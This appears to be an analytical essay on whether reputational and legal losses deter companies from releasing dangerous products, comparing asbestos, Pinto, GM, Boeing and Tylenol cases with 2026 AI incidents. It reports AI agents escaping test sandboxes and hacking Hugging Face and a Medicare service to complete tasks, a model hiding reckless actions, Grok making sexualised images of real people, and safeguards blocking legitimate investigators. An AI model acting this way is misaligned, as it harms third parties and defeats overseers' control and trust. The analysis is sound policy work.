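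Fourteen is a small number, and the banks' late trade reports caused no deaths. Pollution is a closer comparison, since it can physically hurt people who have never dealt with the company. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies which broke American environmental law lost a significant amount of market value, but the loss was about as large as the legal penalties. A summary by the investment firm Mirova, published under the same title, gives the sample as 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with penalty data for 148. Shares fell by 1.69 per cent on average at the first report of an allegation.

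According to Mirova, legal penalties in the cases with data averaged 2.26 per cent of the company's market value, while the average loss in share value was 0.62 per cent. Because the average penalty was larger than the average loss, none of that loss can be attributed to reputation. When the economists excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, but they could not distinguish that share from zero.

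Newer data have not changed the result much. In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) replicated the original result, then ran the same analysis on more recent violations. Share prices fell less than in the original study, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant on average. Fines had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value.

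Accounting fraud is very different, because its victims are the investors whose money the company needs. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) attribute 66.6 per cent of the fall in a company's value after such a fraud is discovered to lost reputation. That loss is more than 7.5 times the legal penalty and more than 2.5 times the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the company's value. A company that lies to its shareholders therefore loses a lot of money even if the legal penalty is small, whereas one that poisons a river mostly loses what the law makes it pay. In VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should fine companies much more for harming third parties than for harming customers.

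These percentages give a rough idea of the deterrent for an AI company. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so if it lost 2.62 per cent of its value for harming its customers, it would lose about $46 billion. That would deter it from a release that would earn $20 billion if the harm was more than about 44 per cent likely and people would certainly trace it to the company. The penalty would therefore deter an obviously dangerous release, but not one with a 1 per cent chance of harm. If the victims were strangers rather than customers, there might be no reputational penalty at all.

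A catastrophe would surely damage a company's reputation more than selling someone the wrong pension. But Armour and colleagues also found that larger companies lose proportionately less reputation, so the penalty may not grow in proportion to a developer's size.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a third party, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, on computers that should have had no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got round the controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face's. The main model involved was an unreleased research model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*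 reports that up to 700 agents cooperated. Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had not ordered the attack and did not know about it for several days.

Hugging Face noticed the harm quickly, but tracing it to OpenAI took longer. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI, which had been investigating its own systems, learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July, under a headline about the two companies partnering to address a "security incident". A developer that cared less about honesty might have kept quiet.

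OpenAI had evidence of the danger but had not recognised it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop dates the start of this behaviour to May. Fear of a scandal could at most have given OpenAI a reason to read its logs more carefully. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the attack, but it leaves out the weeks in which most of the warnings appeared. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

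Hugging Face, the victim, was forgiving. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent", according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, and ETN reports that his co-founder Thomas Wolf said the agents stole no critical data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards on the company's released products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That may well be true, and it is also what a company would want to tell customers wondering whether the same thing could happen to them.

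More cases then came out. *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026), a post by a long-standing critic of the company, relays OpenAI's statement of 25 September that it had notified "dozens of third parties" about possible harm from its models. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* describes the most serious Australian case. In June, during training, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much public money Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin complaints. The model couldn't find the figure, so it broke into a Medicare statistics service, ran commands there, and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI said the model had not reached patient records. The company apologised on 28 September and admitted it should have told the authorities sooner.

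SMARTmania reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools, and that it is setting up a group of independent Australian experts to recommend better ways of reporting incidents. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* reports that OpenAI also held back a new model after it did poorly in safety tests. Sam Altman, its chief executive, signalled that the company would not go ahead with its stock-market listing while safety risks were mounting. An accident can therefore be expensive even when customers stay, since a paused model earns nothing and a company that puts off a listing has to raise its money elsewhere. But OpenAI chose most of these costs itself, and it may have been as worried about the models as about its reputation.

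It is harder to tell whether customers stayed. The attack could have hurt OpenAI's revenue even if that revenue grew all summer. If revenue would have grown by 60 per cent without the attack and grew by 50 per cent with it, the attack cost the company a tenth of the previous year's revenue. To measure the loss, one would need to compare how many customers declined to renew with the figure for similar customers of a rival. A private company has no reason to publish that, or to publish how many engineers quietly left for other jobs.

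There are a few indirect signs of how customers reacted. In October OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Dublin that businesses took a security risk by using Chinese models and would do better with Western ones. She probably would have chosen another subject if she thought buyers no longer trusted OpenAI on security. Hugging Face itself had turned to a Chinese model because the safeguards on commercial models blocked its team from using them to analyse the attack. Those safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers and went through more than 17,000 recorded events. Customers can therefore also turn to another developer's model when the first developer is too careful.

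### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, gave its users what they asked for and hurt other people by doing so. Around the start of 2026, users of X, the social network that xAI then owned, began asking Grok to undress women in photographs that someone else had posted. Grok often complied and published the results as replies, and some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

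xAI can hardly have failed to notice. It had launched a "spicy" setting for its image generator the previous August, and consumer groups had asked American regulators to investigate. The new pictures appeared in public on its own network, and on 3 January Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Yet the company kept the feature running. On 9 January it limited image-making on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could do it but those who could were now customers. Only around 14 January did it say that it would stop Grok from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British regulator, had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened another later that month.

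So xAI kept offering an obviously harmful model for at least a week and a half. The case fits the studies of pollution fairly well, because most of the victims were not paying customers and the company changed course as governments began to act. However, the harm was far smaller than that of a pandemic, and a company that tolerates abusive pictures might still refuse to help anyone make a pathogen.

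xAI lost access to two countries for a time, and it took on legal costs and the risk of fines. Investors do not seem to have fled. The company announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, in the middle of the scandal, although they had presumably agreed the terms earlier. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February, and Los Angeles Times describes SpaceX's own listing later in the year, at $1.7 trillion, as successful. It would be a mistake to conclude that the scandal cost nothing. SpaceX's value rests partly on rockets and satellites, and nobody can observe the advertisers, subscribers and engineers who would have come to xAI if it had behaved better.

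### Do business buyers pay for trust?

A developer that sells mainly to businesses has more to lose from a damaged reputation than one that sells mainly to consumers. A bank that lets AI agents into its payment system has to trust them and explain to its regulator why it does. The Los Angeles Times reports that two customers, neither tied to a long contract, provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion. If both had left after a bad accident, the company would have lost more than $1 billion a year in revenue. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit.

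This is probably the best reply to the gloomy studies of pollution. A factory's customers can buy steel without breathing the smoke, but a business that buys an AI agent lets it into its systems. The business also needs the developer to keep its data private and to warn it when something goes wrong, so a developer that hides accidents from strangers gives its customers a reason to worry.

How well the reply works depends on whether buyers can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Trout thinks ordinary users can judge everyday reliability fairly well, because reviewers publish tests of how often models make things up or write bad code. Businesses have a harder job, because they use the systems more widely, the systems are complicated and change quickly, and developers don't disclose their training data. Some developers therefore promise to cover some of their customers' losses, and insurers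 have begun to sell policies for AI failures. A developer that can get cheap cover has some independent evidence that its product works. Trout works for one of the start-ups in this market, but he acknowledges that the policies so far cover only small and medium accidents with the product, so a buyer can learn little from them about whether the same model could help someone start an epidemic.

We might eventually be able to settle some of this with share prices, but not yet. Anthropic's shares are too new to have the 260 days of price history that Armour and colleagues used. SpaceX has been listed a little longer, but rocket launches also affect its share price. OpenAI has no listed shares, and companies as large as Microsoft and Alphabet sell so much else that the effect of news about one model can be hard to detect in their share prices.

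Anthropic's shares rose by 17 per cent on their first day, after the company had published more than 90 pages of risks. The rise shows that the general prospect of catastrophe did not deter investors at that price. It does not show how they would react to a surprise, because they had already read the warnings. Before the listing, Trevor Noren, an investment analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times, thought investors should worry about the more immediate question of how "model misbehavior" affects AI companies' ability to keep growing.

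### When one company's accident hurts them all

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public and regulators turned against nuclear power, and building plants became slower and less profitable even for companies that had nothing to do with the accident. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout, who makes the comparison with AI, notes that nuclear accidents elsewhere also helped anti-nuclear movements succeed in Germany and Switzerland.

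AI companies share a reputation in the same way, because most people know much more about "AI" than about the differences between Claude and ChatGPT. This weakens the deterrent. Suppose that a disaster would lose five developers $500 billion of business, split equally because the public blames them all. One of them could reduce the chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point by spending $2 billion on better safeguards. That would save the industry $5 billion on average, but the company would save only $1 billion itself, so it doesn't spend the money. The other $4 billion would go to its rivals, who have the same reason not to spend.

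If the public could tell the companies apart, the guilty company might bear, say, $300 billion of the loss. The safeguards would then save it $3 billion on average, so it would buy them. If customers moved to its rivals instead of giving up on AI, the rivals would gain from the disaster and the guilty company would lose even more. Whether reputation restrains a careless developer therefore depends a good deal on whether outsiders know which company did what.

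The Hugging Face attack showed how easily blame can spread. OpenAI had not published the weights of the models involved, but within days the argument in Washington had moved to open models. Perrigo reports that many AI companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging the government not to ban models with published weights. OpenAI signed it too, after it was first published. People had good reason to worry about open models, since observers widely put them only three to six months behind the closed ones that had carried out the attack. But companies with no part in the accident had to defend their business against its consequences.

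A shared reputation can make companies watch one another, as it did in the nuclear industry. After Three Mile Island, Trout writes, American operators realised that they were "hostages of each other". They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and puts pressure on the worst managers. It once leaked damaging information about an operator to the federal regulator, which led to the operator's chief executive leaving. Trout considers the industry an unusually effective example of self-regulation, but he stresses that it was backed by a regulator that could revoke a plant's licence. He thinks the AI companies' nearest equivalent, the Frontier Model Forum, has a very long way to go.

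The same fear can lead companies to hide what happened. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details about both began to come out in court. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed the two sides to settle, and the case ended abruptly. That made it much harder for outsiders to learn anything the remaining evidence could show about how to run a reactor safely or which company was to blame.

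## Have companies in other industries knowingly sold dangerous products?

The lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended before much evidence came out, but in other disputes, courts and official inquiries have obtained letters, test reports and emails from several companies whose products killed people. These documents show that in some cases the staff knew a great deal at the time.

### Asbestos

Johns-Manville was for much of the twentieth century the largest American producer of asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire. People who breathe asbestos dust can develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and cancers that usually appear decades later.

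Managers at Johns-Manville, an asbestos company, knew about asbestosis by the early 1930s. In 1933 the board settled 11 workers' lawsuits for about $30,000, on condition that their lawyer bring no more. Two years later Sumner Simpson, who ran another asbestos company, wrote to Johns-Manville's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and the lawyer agreed. In 1949 a company doctor, Kenneth Smith, reported on 708 workers in Canada and found only four with healthy lungs. He advised against telling the men who were not yet disabled about their condition.

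Smith later testified that he had asked for warning labels in the early 1950s and that the company refused because labels might hurt sales. It added them in 1964. Labels cost almost nothing to print, so the main cost the company expected was lost sales. Controlling the dust would have cost more.

In 1973 a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers strictly liable to an insulation worker, and thousands more people sued. Johns-Manville, by then called Manville, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. Its ordinary business was still profitable, but it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected claims to total around $2 billion. Researchers at the RAND Corporation later estimated that about 730,000 Americans had filed claims against asbestos companies by the end of 2002.

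Manville came out of bankruptcy in 1988 and still makes insulation, now as part of Berkshire Hathaway. Its old shareholders lost most of the company to a trust for the victims, but Manville could not pay for most of the harm it had done. The trust soon ran short of money, and since 1995 it has paid claimants a tenth or less of what it considers their claims worth.

### The Ford Pinto

In 1970, Ford began selling the Pinto, a small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. In 1972, another car hit a stalled Pinto on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw.

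Tamura (1981) sets out the evidence in the appeal court's ruling in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*. Ford's own tests had shown that a collision at 21 miles per hour could puncture the fuel tank. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car like the one that hit Gray's. The test results reached the vice presidents who approved production. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that top management knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. The jury had found for the victims, so the judges had to resolve conflicts in the evidence in the victims' favour, and the ruling gives Ford's account less weight than a history would.

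The popular account of the case relies on a different document, a 1973 analysis by Ford's engineers of the cost of reducing fuel leaks when cars rolled over. They estimated that the changes would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. They valued the harm prevented at about $49.5 million, counting 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. *Mother Jones* magazine published these figures in 1977, and many people still believe that Ford used them to decide that paying Pinto victims would be cheaper than fixing the car.

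The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to a WardsAuto column summarising his findings, Ford prepared the memo for federal regulators, who themselves put a value on human life. The memo dealt with rollovers in American vehicles generally, rather than rear-end crashes, and did not discuss lawsuits.

Ford did weigh safety against cost, though not in the famous memo. The appeal court relied on other evidence against Ford. In April 1971, when the Pinto was already on sale, managers at a product review meeting discussed a report on how much Ford would save by putting off even minimal improvements to its fuel systems.

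Federal investigators counted 27 deaths in Pinto rear-end fires up to 1977, far fewer than the 500 or more that *Mother Jones* had claimed. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in 1978. Fixing them in the factory would have cost $15.30 each, or about $23 million. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages (meant to punish the company, on top of compensation), which would have made the decision look very foolish, but the trial judge cut this to $3.5 million. Indiana also tried Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in another Pinto fire. Epstein describes how Ford had the trial moved because of local prejudice. The jury acquitted the company in 1980, and the Pinto never put it in danger of failing.

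### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) is harder to judge, because for years its engineers knew about a fault but didn't understand that it could kill people. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving, and the airbags might then not inflate in a crash.

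In 2015 GM admitted the facts in a statement that prosecutors attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. The engineer in charge of the ignition switch knew in 2002 that it fell short of GM's specification. He told the supplier he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway. Customers and journalists soon complained that the cars stalled. In 2005 GM rejected several fixes, including a redesigned key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. One manager argued unsuccessfully that losing power steering and power brakes was dangerous enough to justify a fix at any price.

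GM later hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. He told the Senate that the engineers had debated cost because they did not realise the airbags would fail (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch had it strengthened but kept the same part number, so investigators spent years wondering why newer cars had such a different accident record. According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas found that the problem had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and could not work out who had made the decisions. He found no deliberate cover-up.

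The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) disputes this account, arguing that Valukas left out material showing that GM's top managers did regard stalling as a safety defect. Valukas also represented GM in its agreement with prosecutors, so he was not a disinterested source. The facts GM admitted the following year look worse than his summary. In 2005 a senior manager kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting the regulator's attention. Only about 430 customers received the key insert that the bulletin recommended.

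By the spring of 2012, some of GM's staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) reports that they included supervisors and lawyers. The law required GM to report a safety defect within five working days, but the company took about 20 months. For a year of that time, dealers kept selling used cars with the switch, and GM certified those cars as safe. At least one more person died before the recall.

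By September 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths linked to its ignition switches. Its compensation fund, which used a looser test, paid claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). GM also forfeited $900 million to the government, and Gulf Times puts its total costs at more than $2 billion. Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal* reports that prosecutors charged no employees when they announced the settlement.

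GM went bankrupt in 2009 for reasons unrelated to the ignition switch. A new company bought the business in a government-backed rescue, and the old shareholders got almost nothing. The people who owned GM when it rejected the better key had therefore mostly lost their money years before the switch cost the company anything. The new GM argued that the terms of the sale protected it from many of the old company's liabilities, but an appeals court later rejected much of that argument.

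### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX carried a small chance of a very large harm. A flight-control system called MCAS could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed. In March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

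Some people at Boeing had seen the danger of MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when it activated in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, concludes that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The report also blames faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, and a regulator that had become too close to the company. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the report's main findings.

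One cheap remedy was to tell pilots about MCAS and train them to deal with it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), Paul Cassell, who represents victims' families, argues that such training would have prevented both crashes. Boeing had a reason to avoid it, because the company had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. On Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft, that would have come to $150 million.

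After the first crash, Boeing and its American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew what MCAS could do. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. Boeing was already working on new software, so anyone who trusted that estimate could think the fix would probably arrive before another crash. The aircraft kept flying, and the second crash came 132 days after the first.

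Regulators then grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries. By January 2020, Boeing had estimated the cost at more than $18 billion. It replaced its chief executive, who left with about $62 million. Prosecutors charged one employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

The case against the company itself lasted much longer. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 with defrauding the government by misleading the FAA, but agreed not to pursue the charge if the company met certain terms. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken those terms. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, the judge rejected the deal, and the government eventually dropped the charge in exchange for another $1.1 billion. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing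 Criminal Case* (2026) breaks this down into a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes. The $455 million is an odd punishment, since a careful manufacturer would spend money on those programmes anyway.

The families' appeal failed in March 2026, and the court refused to reconsider in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). More than seven years after her husband died in the Ethiopian crash, a widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility for it in a public courtroom for the first time (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*).

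### Johnson & Johnson and Tylenol

Some companies do withdraw dangerous products at their own expense. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that someone had filled with cyanide. The poisoner had apparently tampered with the bottles after they left the factory, so Tylenol's maker, Johnson & Johnson, had not caused the deaths. Within days the company warned the public and recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, worth more than $100 million. Tylenol's market share fell from over a third to less than a tenth, but largely recovered within a year, after the company introduced tamper-resistant packaging.

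Business schools teach Johnson & Johnson's 1982 Tylenol recall as an example of good character, and perhaps it was. But the recall was also in the company's interest. The victims died within hours and the police traced the poison to Tylenol almost immediately, so few people would have bought the capsules anyway.

Johnson & Johnson behaved differently when the alleged harm was slow to appear. In 2018 Reuters reported that the company's talc had sometimes tested positive for small amounts of asbestos from 1971 to the early 2000s, and that the company had not told the public. The company denies that its talc contained asbestos or caused cancer. It tried three times to move the talc lawsuits into a subsidiary's bankruptcy, and courts rejected all three attempts.

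Five famous cases cannot show how often companies knowingly sell dangerous products. People have heard of Johns-Manville and Ford because someone sued and the documents came out. Historians usually find no record of companies that cancelled a product after a bad test, or of companies that sold one anyway and got away with it. Five more cases of either kind would not reveal the true rate. The cases are more useful for checking whether the self-interest argument describes how companies decide.

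### Why the prospect of loss did not stop them

The earlier condition, that a company holds back when its expected loss *p* × *t* × *C* exceeds its gain *G*, also works for a company choosing whether to fix a product. *G* is then the money it saves by not fixing it. If the loss arrives *n* years later and the company discounts future money at a rate *r*, it should pay for the fix when

*p* × *t* × *C* / (1 + *r*)^*n* > *G*.

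GM could have changed the keys of the roughly 2 million cars it later recalled for about $2 million. It refused, and nine years later it began to incur costs from the switch that came to more than $2 billion. Discounted at 8 per cent a year, that loss was worth about half as much at the time of the decision. So even on purely selfish grounds, GM should have changed the keys if it thought there was more than a 0.2 per cent chance of such a loss. Boeing stood to save $150 million and lose $18 billion seven years later, so its threshold was about 1.4 per cent. These calculations leave out other customers and later costs, and they assume that the cheap fix would have worked. But neither company seems to have profited from its decision.

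The self-interest argument failed at GM and Boeing mainly because the people deciding did not see the loss coming. At GM in 2005, one engineer knew the switch was below specification, others knew that the cars stalled, and hardly anyone connected this with the airbags. They thought they were discussing a minor nuisance, so the threat of bankruptcy could not influence them. Staff can also get used to warning signs that would have alarmed them at first. By 2012 some people at GM did understand, but admitting the problem now meant admitting the delay as well, which became more embarrassing with each month of silence.

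At Ford and Johns-Manville, by contrast, senior executives did know of the danger, and the companies may have judged their interests correctly. If each of the 27 Pinto deaths had cost Ford $560,000, about what the jury awarded Gray's family, the total would have been roughly $15 million, less than the $23 million cost of the fix. Compensating badly burned survivors like Grimshaw could cost much more, but many families would have settled for less, so compensation may or may not have been cheaper than the fix. The judges in Grimshaw's case wrote that a manufacturer may find it more profitable to treat compensation as a cost of doing business than to correct the defect, and gave this as a reason for punitive damages.

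Of the four companies that sold a defective or dangerous product, only Johns-Manville went bankrupt because of it, and the bankruptcy came far too late to deter anyone who had made the early decisions. It came 47 years after the company's lawyer agreed, in 1935, that the less said about asbestos, the better. Discounted at 8 per cent a year, a dollar lost 47 years from now is worth less than 3 cents today. The managers of 1935 could expect to retire on their pensions before any losses came, and most of them did.

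Most of the victims in these cases were customers, passengers or employees. Event studies find that companies suffer larger reputational losses when they harm people they do business with than when they harm others, so these companies should have had an unusually strong self-interested reason to avoid the harm. A developer whose model helped a criminal attack strangers would have less reputational damage to fear.

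### Where the comparison with AI weakens

A single AI release could cause sudden, very large harm, such as an epidemic or a power grid failure. In one respect, this risk should deter a developer more than the prospect of asbestos claims deterred Johns-Manville, because everyone would notice the harm within weeks, while the executives who approved the release were still in their jobs. If investigators could trace the harm to the model, the company might face ruin almost at once.

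But when harm is sudden, a company also can't learn from smaller accidents first. Ford sold so many Pintos that a few fires were nearly certain, and it could have estimated how many from ordinary accident statistics. A developer deciding whether to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe has no such statistics. If it releases the model, there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing happens and the executive who ignored the warning looks sensible. Boeing had one crash to learn from before the second. The first AI catastrophe could do more harm than both crashes combined, and could cost more than the developer is worth.

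When something goes wrong, an AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off every user within hours. By contrast, GM had to persuade the owners of more than 2 million cars to bring them in, and asbestos from the 1950s is still in the walls of schools. A company can therefore reasonably accept some risks in a hosted model that it should refuse in a product it can't get back. It also has less excuse for keeping the model available once it knows about a danger. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model whose weights the company has published, because it can't withdraw them.

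However, a company that can withdraw a product quickly may not do so. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX almost everywhere within three days of the second crash, and they could have done so after the first. xAI could have stopped Grok from undressing people in photographs on the first day, but it took at least a week and a half. A developer would find it expensive to switch off a model that its customers have built their businesses on, and it might want to be very sure of the danger first.

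## What have AI developers done when they judged a model dangerous?

AI developers have several times held back a model before it had hurt anyone outside the company. The public learned of these decisions from the companies' own announcements, not from lawsuits. The companies also published unusually detailed accounts of their tests, though they chose what to include.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of fairly convincing English. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, said the world needed time to prepare, according to an Economist article in Mint. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

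OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 because it worried the model might be dangerous, but GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi says the worry was still reasonable because OpenAI didn't know what it had built or what large amounts of machine-written text would do. The danger was only a possibility, and the delay cost OpenAI little because it had no paying customers for its language models. Some critics remember the episode as a publicity stunt, and they brought it up when Amodei, by then running Anthropic, gave a similar warning seven years later.

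### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". Anthropic was most worried about hacking. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic had spent the previous weeks using the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

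The danger in this case was close to obvious. thezvi argues that if anyone with a credit card could have used the model, attackers would have had ways into nearly all the world's software. Some customers would certainly have tried to break in, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that it trusted to stop them. hugobowne's *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results, notes that the company's safety framework didn't require it to withhold the model.

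Anthropic did give selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before criminals had a similar tool. The first partners included Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, which competes with Anthropic. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It later added more partners. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

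Anthropic also kept using the model internally. Its staff had an early version from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, according to hugobowne, in *Claude Mythos Preview*. In a report on the model's risks, Anthropic wrote that staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and other work. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes a passage explaining that the company gave the model more powers than earlier models and checked on it less often, because it was so reliable. But Anthropic added that when the model did fail, which was rare, it sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task, and that earlier versions had occasionally seemed to hide this. Anthropic therefore accepted a small chance that the model would cause harm while working for its staff, even though it would not release the model to strangers whose misuse was almost certain to cause harm.

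The restraint probably cost Anthropic little for its size, and a purely selfish company could easily have made the same choice. Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year in April, so $100 million was a little over a day's revenue. Outsiders don't know how much it would have earned by selling Mythos Preview to everyone, but if that had raised revenue by a tenth, it would have brought in about $500 million over the nine weeks before Anthropic released a similar model. A company worth $800 billion, Ball's figure for Anthropic, should be willing to give up the combined $600 million if this reduced its chance of ruin by more than 0.075 percentage points.

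On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards prevent ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview received Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards removed.

This was consistent with Anthropic's April statement, quoted by Willison, that it eventually wanted people to use models of this class at scale and would first try out new safeguards on a less dangerous model. But nine weeks is a short time to go from inadequate safeguards to adequate ones. By September, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic described this model and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, as having the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it had released.

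### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. The highest is Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal.

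On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face.

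By 1 September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Testers found that the model had escaped a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer after the browser opened a single file. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. While the company was testing it on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported.

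OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. Some cybersecurity customers got it first, and most paying customers followed. The general version will check code for security problems but will not write a working demonstration of an attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Only approved defenders can get a version that refuses fewer requests.

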